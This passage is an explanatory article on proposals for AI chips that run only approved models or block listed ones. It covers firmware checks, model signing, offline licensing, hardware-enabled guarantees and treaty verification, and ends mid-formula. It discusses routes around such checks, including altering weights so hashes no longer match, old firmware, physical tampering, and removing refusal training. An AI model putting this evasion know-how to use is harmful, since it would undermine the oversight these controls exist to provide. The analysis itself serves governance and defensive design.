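# Allowlists and denylists of AI models in chip firmware

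## What a chip would check before running a model

Allowlists and denylists of AI models are two proposed ways of limiting what an AI chip will run. A chip with an allowlist would run only models that some authority has approved, while one with a denylist would run any model except those on a register of banned models. In either design, the check would be in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip or board and starts before the operating system, so that the computer's owner could not easily switch it off. The chips are mostly GPUs, graphics processors that also suit the huge number of multiplications AI needs.

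Nobody has documented an AI chip on sale that checks models against an allowlist or a denylist. Existing checks concern other things, such as location. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs will have to prove where those GPUs are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. This requirement does not cover which models the GPUs run.

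Model lists are appealing largely because of models that anyone can download. Nobody can recall or patch such a model after release, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of proposals for controlling AI through its chips. But every copy still needs a chip to run on.

### Weights and derivatives

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. For example, a single unit with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.8 and −0.3 outputs 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.3), or 1.3. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are right, so the weights hold whatever the network has learned. Kimi K3, a recent language model that one government considered banning, has 2.8 trillion weights.

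Developers save a model's weights to files and load them to run the model. If the developer publishes the files, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then copy, change and run it, and many people do change such models. A derivative is a model made from another by further training, compression, merging or conversion to another file format. Compression can be as simple as rounding each weight, for example from 0.8137 to 0.81, which shrinks the file and leaves the model's answers almost exactly the same. Further training can change a model much more. It can add abilities that the original lacked or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so a derivative of a harmless model can be harmful.

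### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

The simplest way for a chip to recognise a model on a list is by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. It turns "Hello", which differs by a single bit, into one beginning 185f8db3. A file of a hundred gigabytes also produces a 64-character string. A denylist could consist of hashes, and the chip would compute the hash of what it is about to run and look it up. This reliably identifies exact copies of a listed file, but it misses altered ones, since even rounding the weights produces a file with an entirely different hash.

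A digital signature also shows who approved a file. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can forge it without the secret key. Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue. According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a program writes a manifest listing each of the model's files and its hash, then signs the whole bundle. A customer who downloads the catalogue's 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1 can recompute the hashes and compare them with those in the manifest.

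A match proves that the files haven't changed since Nvidia signed them, but not that the model is safe. The check is also optional. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* describes it as a command that users run on their own machines. An allowlist in firmware would use the same calculation, but a failed check would stop the model from running.

A check on models only works if the chip's owner cannot replace the part that does the checking. Chips therefore need a root of trust, the keys and code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip and on which all later checks depend. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how this works on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses on each chip during manufacture. At start-up, in a process called Secure Boot, a small security processor goes through its own secure start, verifies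 Nvidia's signature on the main firmware and only then launches it. The H100 already enforces a kind of allowlist, but only for its own firmware and with Nvidia as the only approved author.

### From the disk to the chip

Several pieces of software handle a model on its way from the disk to the chip. A framework, such as PyTorch, opens the weight files and copies the weights into the computer's main memory. The driver, the program the operating system uses to control the GPU, then sets up their transfer across a connector into the GPU's own memory (80 gigabytes on the H100s that Gu and colleagues studied). Inside the GPU, a control processor running Nvidia's firmware handles start-up and allocates resources. Finally, the framework sends over short programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers.

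A check in the driver would be the quickest to introduce. It would also be the weakest, because the driver runs on the owner's computer, and owners can easily modify or replace software, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) observe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how chips might enforce rules on AI.

The chip's firmware is a more secure place for the check. With Secure Boot, the chip runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Many devices also have rollback protection, which stores a minimum version number and would stop the owner from reinstalling firmware that predates the check. The same mechanism could stop an owner from restoring an out-of-date list. Petrie and Aarne caution that Secure Boot does not fully withstand physical attacks on the chip. They also point out that nobody else could add a check without the manufacturer's help, since only the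 manufacturer can sign the firmware.

A third place to keep the list is a separate security processor. The H100 has two, including one called SEC2 that can decrypt and verify data arriving from outside. A list kept there would be harder for the owner, and everyone else, to reach. Nvidia publishes so little about these processors that Gu and colleagues had to infer their roles by intercepting traffic between the software and the chip. They also found that Nvidia's patents and a company talk disagree on which processor sets up the chip's protected mode. An authority that relied on such a list would have trouble confirming that it worked as promised.

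Petrie and Aarne say that purpose-built circuits would give the best security but would take years to become widespread. They estimate that chips with the new hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on them. The main reason to consider firmware is that it can be installed on chips already in use.

### What arrives at the chip

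A model no longer has a file name when it reaches the chip. The chip receives blocks of numbers, in whatever order the software sends them, and short programs to run on them. The numbers may also differ from those on the disk. *The Ingestion Tax* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how weights travel through a computer, describes running Kimi K3 on a single Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Most of K3 is a 1.4-terabyte pool of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few work at a time (16 of 896 in each layer that uses them). The machine fetched about 24 gigabytes of experts from storage for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the complete model was never in memory at once. For the part that did stay in memory, the standard framework converted each weight from an 8-bit number to a 32-bit one while copying it.

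A hash of the published file would not match anything in that stream. A list could instead hold a hash for each block, but then the software would have to deliver the blocks cut and formatted exactly as the list expects, and hashing them all takes time. Si and colleagues also removed the copying step. On machines where the processor and GPU share one memory, as Apple's do, the GPU can read the file's contents in place, and the weights reached it six to ten times faster than by the frameworks' ordinary routes. Across the connector to a separate GPU, the same method was 39 times slower, so data-centre GPUs like the H100 will presumably continue to receive copies. A check that runs during copying would suit those GPUs but miss weights read in place on an Apple machine.

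The programs are easier to check than the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls meant to keep weights from being stolen, already calls for accelerators to verify that code is signed before they execute it, down to the individual operations. But the same program for multiplying two blocks of numbers can be used for any model, and for other work such as weather forecasting, so approving it doesn't show which weights it will multiply.

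Some owners will also have reason to hide what they are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists identifying weights that someone may have disguised as an unsolved problem. The proposals often rely on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of which software it is running. Attestation on the H100 currently covers the GPU and its configuration. Extending it to identify a model is hard, according to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), partly because so much of the hardware and software is proprietary.

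### What happens to an unknown model

An allowlist and a denylist both let approved models run and block banned ones. They differ on models that nobody has approved or banned, which an allowlist blocks and a denylist lets run. The table shows the outcome for five kinds of model, assuming the chip recognises only exact matches, by signature or by hash.

| Kind of model | Chip with an allowlist | Chip with a denylist |
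|---|---|---|
| Approved | Runs | Runs |
| Banned | Does not run | Does not run |
| Derivative of an approved model | Does not run until the authority signs it | Runs |
| Derivative of a banned model | Does not run | Runs until the authority adds it to the register |
| Never examined | Does not run | Runs |

An allowlist tends to err by blocking harmless models. If a hospital further trains an approved model on its own records, the result is a new file, and the chip will not run it. A denylist tends to err by letting banned models through, because even a lightly compressed copy of one is a new file, which the chip will run. Someone whose harmless model fails to start will complain the same day, while a banned model that runs under a new hash may go unnoticed indefinitely. This difference is an old argument in computer security for refusing by default, and *SoK* (2024), a review of secure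 defaults in software, accordingly classes denylists as violating the "fail-safe default" principle and allowlists as following it.

Scher also prefers an allowlist, but for a different reason. He considers a hypothetical international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence, under which chips must not run models able to do forbidden research. Nobody can reliably establish what a model is unable to do, so nobody can compile a complete denylist of dangerous models. The same uncertainty makes it hard to decide which models belong on an allowlist. Scher suggests filtering training data, making models "unlearn" skills, training them to refuse, and testing them before approval, but grants that all of these are currently far from robust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns against irrevocable approvals, because people may learn how dangerous a model is only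 long after its release. An allowlist therefore needs a way to revoke approval of a model that has already been signed, and every chip has to receive the revocation.

An allowlist must also allow for GPU work that does not involve AI models, such as rendering films and simulating weather. A chip that required a signature on every block of data would be useless for this work, but a chip that exempted such data would need some way to distinguish it from model weights. A denylist does not need to make this distinction because it only has to recognise particular models.

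How much these differences matter depends on coverage of weights already published, the burden on ordinary users and researchers, and evasion. An allowlist covers all published weights from the day it takes effect, including copies on private disks that no authority has seen, while a denylist covers only those that somebody has found and named. Neither covers a copy running on an older chip without the check. Someone who produces ten experimental derivatives in a day would need ten approvals under an allowlist and none under a denylist. Stolen signing keys or a firmware flaw would defeat either list. Disguising a model helps mainly against a denylist, which lets any unrecognised model run. Under an allowlist, making a model unfamiliar doesn't help unless the chip fails to recognise it as a model at all.

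### Locking models to chips

These checks are easily confused with the reverse idea, in which a model's owner ties it to authorised chips so that a thief cannot use it elsewhere. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and Saravanan, 2024) is motivated by companies' wish to keep their expensive models confidential. A 2025 poster by Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues on the same work describes two methods. "Hard" locking derives a key from physical quirks of the authorised hardware, such as the state of its memory cells at power-on, and scrambles the weights so that only that key restores them. "Soft" locking trains the model to work well in one hardware configuration and badly in others. In their tests, a soft-locked image classifier was 92 to 94 per cent accurate on a standard set of pictures in the authorised configuration, and lost more than 80 percentage points outside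 it.

Other schemes rely on encryption. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format for distributing language models. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a small device receives an encrypted model and passes it to a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Software there verifies the model's signature, then decrypts and runs the model. This resembles an allowlist because a chip checks a signature, but its purpose is to keep one model from being copied or altered, and the rest of the device can still run other models. Such encryption cannot restrict the use of open-weight models, because unencrypted copies are already public. An allowlist or denylist restricts which models the chip will run, so it has to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

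### Model lists among the hardware proposals

Ansari's survey, dated April 2026, sorts the hardware proposals published since 2022 into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor chips, for instance by counting their operations or tracking their location. Six verify claims about what chips have done, and seven enforce rules, with measures ranging from export controls to off-switches built into the chip. None of the 20 is a list of permitted or banned models. The closest is an administrative measure in which a cloud company's staff, rather than its chips, can refuse to deploy an unlicensed model. Several of the mechanisms involve operating licences, which are signed permissions that a chip needs to keep working and that expire unless renewed. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe such licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Such a licence determines whether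 a chip may work at all, and need not depend on which model the chip runs.

The omission probably reflects the field's focus on training. Ansari writes that most of the mechanisms address the training of new models, and that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference, the running of finished ones. A model list would apply to inference. Scher's catalogue of June 2026 includes "restricting chips to only run approved models" as one of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. He ranks it last of the five that concern what known chips are doing. The closest precedent he finds is digital rights management, the copy protection on films, music and software, and he describes its track record as poor.

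## Firmware rules in proposals for verifying AI agreements

Scher had already listed similar rules in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a report written with Lisa Thiergart at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart examine how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They assume that any cheating would come from governments with ample money and expertise. An appendix of "building blocks" lists possible measures, from satellite images to rewards for whistleblowers, and estimates how feasible most of them are and how long they would take.

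### Workload approval and firmware restrictions

Two of the building blocks come close to a model list. Under "workload approval", a verifier approves each job in advance, and the chip works only if the job carries a valid signature. Under "software and firmware restrictions", the chip offers only approved functions. For example, it might block its own use in training spread over more than 16 GPUs, or in training any model that an international authority has not approved. A firmware update would specify the approved functions, and rollback protection would stop the owner from undoing the update. Neither example concerns running finished models, though the same mechanisms could presumably be used for that.

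Scher and Thiergart rate both measures "Medium", meaning that they require some new technology, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop it in a year. They estimate that designing and introducing the measures would take two to five years, assuming political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates, so the measures could take longer.

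A verifier may need extensive access to the developer's algorithms to approve workloads. Firmware restrictions must withstand an owner's attempts to get around them, which is harder if the restrictions are not tied to licences that expire. Both workload approval and firmware restrictions could be very difficult to make robust on existing hardware.

Scher and Thiergart write that the choice between an "allow list" and a "disallow list" probably affects how feasible firmware restrictions are. They don't say which is more feasible, or whether the difference lies in building, updating or defending the list.

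Two other building blocks in the same appendix may provide part of an answer. In the first, an authority certifies particular operations, such as running the Llama 70B model on a certain Nvidia server, and issues the code for them. Chips run only that code. Scher and Thiergart again rate this "Medium", at two to five years. The second lets chips run anything except certain operations, such as backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight during training. Scher and Thiergart rate this "Low", at 2 to 15 years, and add that it may be impossible because backpropagation is mathematically similar to other operations. Blocking it would probably require replacing the software used for AI with approved libraries and stopping developers from writing code outside them.

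An allowlist therefore looks easier than a denylist for operations, but the same may not be true for models. A denylist of models would be much easier to build than a denylist of operations, because a hash identifies an exact copy of a banned model perfectly, while nobody has an equally precise test for backpropagation. An allowlist of operations is also less restrictive than an allowlist of models, since code certified for Llama 70B would presumably run any derivative with the same layout. To exclude derivatives, the chip would also have to check the weights, as a 2026 proposal for GPUs that load only certified models would require.

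### Authorisation in eight treaty proposals

Rules about what a chip may run are common in proposals for AI treaties, but they mostly concern training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, including Scher and Thiergart's. Six include some form of authorisation, the paper's term for approving in advance what can run on a chip. Four would have an authority approve training runs before they start, and three would use operating licences enforced by firmware. Two would license developers or users, and two would make cloud companies check who their customers are. By comparison, seven of the eight would send inspectors into data centres.

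The comparison has no category for approving finished models before they run. Under authorisation, it lists only firmware licences for Scher and Thiergart, although their appendix includes workload approval. Koopmanschap and Barten grouped similar policies because some sources list as many as a hundred, and workload approval may have been lost as a result.

### Offline licensing

The firmware licences in these proposals come from a mechanism called offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a firmware update could deliver. It was meant to help enforce the American export controls of October 2022 by making smuggled chips stop working when their licences ran out.

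Each licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, this would last just under eight days. The regulator signs the licence with its secret key, and the chip then handles it in four steps:

1. At start-up, after verifying its own firmware, the chip looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible figure. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
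2. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and does no computation.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number, so that the owner cannot use the licence again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down the allowance as it works. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

The chip does not need an internet connection, since the owner can deliver the licence on a physical drive. Petrie thinks the regulator, not chipmakers, should decide who gets licences, because refusing a customer could hurt a chipmaker's business.

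Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months, partly because the chip does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. He expects the design to be simpler in this respect than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. A chip with a model list would have to make such distinctions, so it would probably take longer to develop.

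Offline licensing depends on rollback protection, since an owner could otherwise return to older signed firmware that does not require a licence. Petrie would ask owners to raise the chip's minimum version number when they install the new firmware and to prove with an attestation that they have done so. Even then, if a signed release contains a flaw, an owner can keep using it indefinitely on a chip whose minimum version number still allows it.

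The chip must also record used licences in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests spare fuses, of which there may be only tens or hundreds. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept 100 licences, enough for about two years of eight-day licences or 25 years of three-month ones. A register of banned models would not fit in these fuses, since a single SHA-256 hash takes 256 bits. The chip would have to keep the register in ordinary memory, signed by the authority, and reserve the protected memory for the register's version number.

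### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A model list, unlike an operating licence, needs a component that can inspect the chip's workload. Three 2025 reports commissioned by the British research funder ARIA describe such a component as part of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Two are *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* and a technical study by Petrie and Aarne. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, covers treaties.

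In a flexHEG, a second chip called the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the machine. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, sign statements about the AI chip's work, and block that work. Ideally its design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. If somebody breaks in, the enclosure wipes the chips' secret keys and, if configured to do so, permanently disables the AI chip.

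Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for outsiders to add a guarantee processor, because data centres can fit a card from a different manufacturer. This placement suits rules about training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data, better than it suits model lists. If a machine loads a model from its own disk, the weights don't cross the network, and the card would have to read them from the GPU's memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify such readings.

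The reports include something close to a model allowlist. Among the rules that a flexHEG could enforce, Aarne and Petrie mention running only particular models with particular safeguards switched on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* develops this idea into a "baseline ruleset", a restricted mode for chips whose licence or rules have expired. These chips could still run models that authorities had signed as safe, and common non-AI jobs such as simulations. If the authorities signed most of the popular models, many chips used for inference might never need a licence. Only model developers would apply for one, which would spare ordinary users much of the burden of an allowlist. But the baseline is designed to be hard to update so that governments cannot take it away, so a mistaken approval could be permanent.

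The three reports consider blocking kinds of work, such as large training runs or the processing of certain biological data, but none proposes a list of banned models. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could recognise malicious use, because searching for flaws in a computer system is the same computation whether the user means to fix or exploit them. With a list of banned models, the chip would not have to judge intent, but the authority would have to decide in advance whether a model was too dangerous for anyone to run, even for good reasons.

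### A chip kept offline for a year

Suppose a company disconnects a chip from the internet on January 1 and keeps it offline for a year. The authority bans one model on the first day of each month from February to November, and the company has copies of all ten.

With a plain denylist, the chip still has the January register and runs all ten banned models until the end of the year. It runs the first for 11 months after its ban and the last for two, for a total of 65 months across the ten. Rollback protection does not help, because it stops the company from installing an older register but does not make it install a newer one. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are enough when a chip only reports which rules it follows, but not when it has to enforce new ones. This problem has already occurred on personal computers that keep a register of banned start-up software. The authority cannot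 send the chip an order to stop either, because the owner controls what reaches it. For that reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls expiring licences the only reliable remote off-switch.

Petrie and Aarne's solution is to put a minimum version number for the rules in each licence. The chip then works only if it has a current licence and rules at least as new as the licence requires. For the register, three-month licences mean that the company must install the latest rules on April 1, July 1 and October 1. It can bring the licence and the rules on a drive. No banned model then runs for more than two months after its ban, and the combined total for all banned models falls from 65 months to 11. If the company refuses to renew the licence, the chip stops working on April 1, even for weather simulations.

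These figures assume that the licence expires on a date. Petrie's licences count cycles, so an idle chip does not use them up. A chip left idle until December could then start with its January register and three months of allowed work remaining. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor to have a secure clock. Licences issued in advance cause a similar problem, because each can require only the newest version that existed when the authority signed it. With a year's supply issued in January, the company could run the ten models as freely as under the plain denylist. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licences, they ask for attestations that chips have used their old ones.

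With an allowlist, none of the ten models ever runs unless the authority approved it. If the authority approved them all before January, an offline chip runs them all year, because a revocation, like a ban, has to reach the chip to take effect. Approvals are easier to deliver because a signature can be included with the model's files. Even without an update, the chip could run a model that the authority signed in June.

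| What the offline chip is asked to run | Plain denylist | Denylist tied to three-month licences | Allowlist using signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banned model that was never approved | Runs all year | Runs until the first renewal after the ban | Never runs |
| A banned model approved before January | Runs all year | Runs until the first renewal after the ban | Runs all year |
| A harmless model released in June | Runs | Runs | Runs once the authority signs it |
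| An approved model, if the owner stops renewing licences | Runs; no licence needed | Stops on April 1 | Runs; no licence needed |

An allowlist could also be tied to licences, which would close the gap in the second row. The owner would then have to renew licences as well as wait for approvals.

### Who may change the list

Under a treaty, no single government should be able to ban or approve models for everyone. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips accept a change to their firmware or rules only if all the participants, or some large fraction of them, have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give the general form as *k* of *n*, in which the chip stores the public keys of *n* parties and installs an update if at least *k* of them have validly signed it. With seven states and a threshold of five, any three states can block a change, because the other four are too few to approve it. Different kinds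 of change can have different thresholds, and an update can alter the threshold or the list of parties. Petrie also proposes that several regulators sign each operating licence, so that a thief would need more than one key.

The same threshold has different effects on denylists and allowlists. With a denylist, three of the seven states can block a ban and keep a model running everywhere, and the country whose company published it may well want to. With an allowlist, three states can keep a rival's new model off every chip covered by the treaty, but they can also prevent the others from revoking a model's approval. A low threshold for bans and revocations and a higher one for approvals would favour caution, but it would also make it easier for a few governments to use safety as a pretext against a competitor.

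If rules expire, a deadlock between states could leave every chip without valid rules. Aarne and Petrie consider extending the existing rules when states disagree, or having chips fall back on the baseline ruleset. David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEGs included permanent limits on future rules, so that no later majority could, for example, make chips report on their owners. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-authored, concludes that early versions probably could not achieve this. Such limits would require a layer of firmware that nobody could ever update and that would have to be almost perfect from the start.

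A government could not easily leave such an agreement by itself, since it could not rewrite the rules on chips already made. If it had its own chip industry, it could still start making chips without the mechanism, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for other governments to react.

Governments would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They guess that this might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. Using two processors would protect each bloc against a hidden weakness in the other's, but they add that it may also make sabotage easier, since one compromised processor could disrupt the chip.

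### Physical tampering

Petrie acknowledges that offline licensing implemented only in firmware is vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip. His main reassurance is that these attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider firmware licences on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", though they think security cameras in the data centre might make up for this weakness.

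Petrie's argument is reasonable for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips. It is much weaker for a model list because, as Aarne and Petrie observe, breaking rules on deployment or further training may require compromising only a few chips. Kimi K3, as described earlier, can run on one Apple computer, though slowly.

The difference also affects inspections. Aarne and Petrie propose closely examining a random sample of perhaps one in a thousand finished devices. If somebody had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. For ten compromised devices, which might be enough to run a banned model, it would be about 1 per cent.

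A tamper-proof enclosure would be stronger than firmware. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest American rating for protecting cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers have broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a national government could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

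Protecting an AI chip this way also makes it harder to cool and repair. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to get out through the enclosure. Chips also break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to hardware. Technicians could not simply open a sealed enclosure to make repairs, so Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside.

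### Chips already in use

Petrie hoped that within a year a firmware update could bring offline licensing to chips already sold. Nvidia's documentation for one version of the H100 mentions Secure Boot, rollback protection and key revocation, so he infers that the chip has the essential features. Governments could order owners to install the update, or make installation a condition of buying more chips. Scher and Thiergart, however, think the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough for an international agreement, and that new chips could be necessary.

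An authority would also have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Known smaller companies own some of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Aarne and Petrie would first take a census of existing data-centre chips, then hope to recall and refit some of them.

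Consumer GPUs would probably be exempt. The best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre GPUs, but governments could not practically recall those already sold. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could run and modify models on these cards. They argue mainly that such users would be unlikely to obtain the weights of powerful models, because flexHEGs would keep those weights inside protected data centres. This argument does not apply to open-weight models.

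## A 2026 proposal for GPUs that load only certified models

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 post on an online forum, is mainly about weights that anyone can download. It proposes that a GPU load a model's tensors, the blocks of numbers that hold its weights, only if the model has a certificate showing that it meets a safety standard. In effect, the GPU would have an allowlist of models.

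The author worries most about large-scale cyberattacks by AI agents. Companies that keep their weights private train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also screen inputs and outputs and watch for suspicious activity across many conversations. When a company publishes its weights, the refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that goes with them, and further training can undo it. The White House has begun to review leading American models before release, but the author notes that most of the strongest open-weight models come from China and don't go through these reviews. These models still need GPUs, which are scarce and mostly Nvidia's.

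### A check in Nvidia's software

The proposal would put the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its GPUs. New GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA, so anyone who bought one would also get the check. Older GPUs could run without it, but the author expects them to be a slow and expensive way to run the largest models.

Like any check in the driver, this one would be quick to introduce and easy for owners to defeat. It also wouldn't cover chips that don't use CUDA, such as the one in the Apple computer that ran Kimi K3.

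In one reply, a commenter recommends building the check into the chip, as Apple does for apps, and points out that some Nvidia GPUs can already attest to the software they are running. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models on such GPUs, uses this to assure customers that it cannot read their conversations. But attestation doesn't stop a GPU from running anything. A Tinfoil customer who receives a bad attestation can decline to send a message, but when people run a model on their own GPU, nobody else checks the attestation. A regulator would have to make something the owner needs, such as an operating licence, depend on a good attestation. The commenter also passes on an expert's warning that Nvidia's implementation has probably had little testing, so skilled attackers might well find a flaw.

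Because CUDA's source code is secret, the author built a prototype on SEV-SNP, a trusted execution environment in AMD's server processors. Software in this environment can check a certificate without interference from the machine's owner, but the owner can still run a model outside it. To block uncertified models, the GPU would have to refuse weights from outside the environment, which would require the GPU maker's cooperation. The author thinks the economics are harder than the technology, and asks why Nvidia would limit what its customers can run when demand for its chips has made it so successful.

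### What a web certificate proves

The author compares the scheme with the certificates behind HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. A website that wants visitors gets a certificate from an authority such as Let's Encrypt to show that it will handle their data safely. Likewise, a developer who wanted a model to run on GPUs would get a certificate for the model.

An ordinary web certificate proves only that the applicant controls a domain name. The authority typically gives the applicant a random code to place on the site, checks that it is there, and then signs a certificate linking the name to the site's public key. Software can do all this in seconds, and the test has a definite answer. The certificate doesn't show whether the site is honest, so a fake shop can get one for its own address and collect customers' card numbers over an encrypted connection.

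No comparable test can prove a model safe, as the author accepts. Evaluators can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to help with an attack, but if they fail, someone else might still succeed. A safety certificate would therefore record a judgement, and two competent authorities might disagree. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, which does little harm when all of them apply the same simple test. If GPUs also accepted certificates from many authorities, a developer could take a rejected model to a more lenient one.

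A browser checks a certificate to protect its user from impostors, so the user has no reason to interfere, whereas a GPU would check a model against the wishes of an owner who wants to run it. A 2023 forerunner of the proposal, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, concedes that "the hardware and software are in the hands of the enemy" and that obscurity cannot protect them forever. The paper relies partly on controlling who receives GPUs, to make it harder for people who would misuse them to get hundreds of thousands. That might prevent a huge hostile deployment, but a few GPUs can be enough to run a finished model.

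### Certifying that a model is unaltered

The 2026 proposal is to certify a model's integrity rather than its safety, because nobody can certify safety reliably. The GPU would load a model only if its weights exactly matched those the developer released. This assumes that developers generally release models with decent safeguards, and that the main danger comes from people who remove them.

Unlike safety, integrity is easy to test, and the tools already exist. Nvidia signs its catalogue with OpenSSF Model Signing, an open format in which one signature covers the model's weights, configuration files and tokenizer. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. The format can also include optional information, such as a version number or training details, and an authority could presumably add the result of a safety test.

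The format does not specify who may sign. A publisher can use an organisation's existing keys, a certificate it has issued to itself, or Sigstore, a signing system that ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log (Gan and Ghodsi, *Sentry*, 2025). If GPUs accepted all of these, somebody could remove a model's safeguards, sign the result and release it as a new original. To prevent this, an authority would have to decide which developers' signatures count, so a rule about unaltered models would become an allowlist of developers.

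The rule would also let every GPU run an unaltered model capable of serious cyberattacks if a trusted developer had published it. The model's training might make it refuse most harmful requests, but users can sometimes get around refusals by changing their prompts. The author describes screening and monitoring as the last resort against such manipulation, and an unaltered open-weight model comes without them.

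### Exempting less capable models

Certifying only originals would stop researchers and hobbyists from running the many harmless derivatives of popular models. The author suggests applying the rule only to dangerously powerful models, for example those at or above ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could significantly help someone make weapons such as biological ones.

A chip cannot determine a model's level from its weights. Testers measure it by giving the model tasks and judging the answers, often over weeks, and the level can rise later if somebody trains the model further or finds a better way to use it. The exemption therefore depends on how the chip treats untested models. If the chip lets them run, it is using a denylist of models that testers have found to be powerful, and derivatives of those models will also run because the chip doesn't recognize them.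 If it blocks untested models, even the smallest hobby project needs a certificate that its model is weak.

A chip could measure a model's size, at least roughly, so a rule might exempt models below a certain number of weights. The rule should count weights rather than go by file size, because a model with 120 billion weights takes up 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 60 gigabytes at 4 bits. Even the number of weights is a poor guide to danger, since developers keep making small models more capable. A limit that was sensible one year might exempt a dangerous model the next, and if the authority kept lowering it, more and more ordinary users would need certificates.

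The earlier proposal, from 2023, would instead apply its rules to people who want large amounts of computing power. Its author expects that small research groups would rarely encounter the system. Most users would be unaffected, but the rules would also miss an individual running a dangerous downloaded model.

### The time to check 500 gigabytes

Hashing a large model used to be slow, partly because standard hash functions such as SHA-256 work through a file in order. SHA-256 mixes each small block with the result from the block before, so a computer cannot start on the second block until it has finished the first. Gan and Ghodsi's program, Sentry, avoids this with a Merkle tree. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each one independently, so a GPU can work on thousands of blocks at once. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains. An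 8.6-gigabyte model has about a million blocks and needs 20 or so rounds of pairing.

Sentry also offers a method that does not require the blocks to arrive in order. It computes a hash *h* for each block *Mᵢ* together with the block's position *i*, and adds up the results:

*H* = *h*(1, *M*₁) + *h*(2, *M*₂) + … + *h*(*n*, *Mₙ*)

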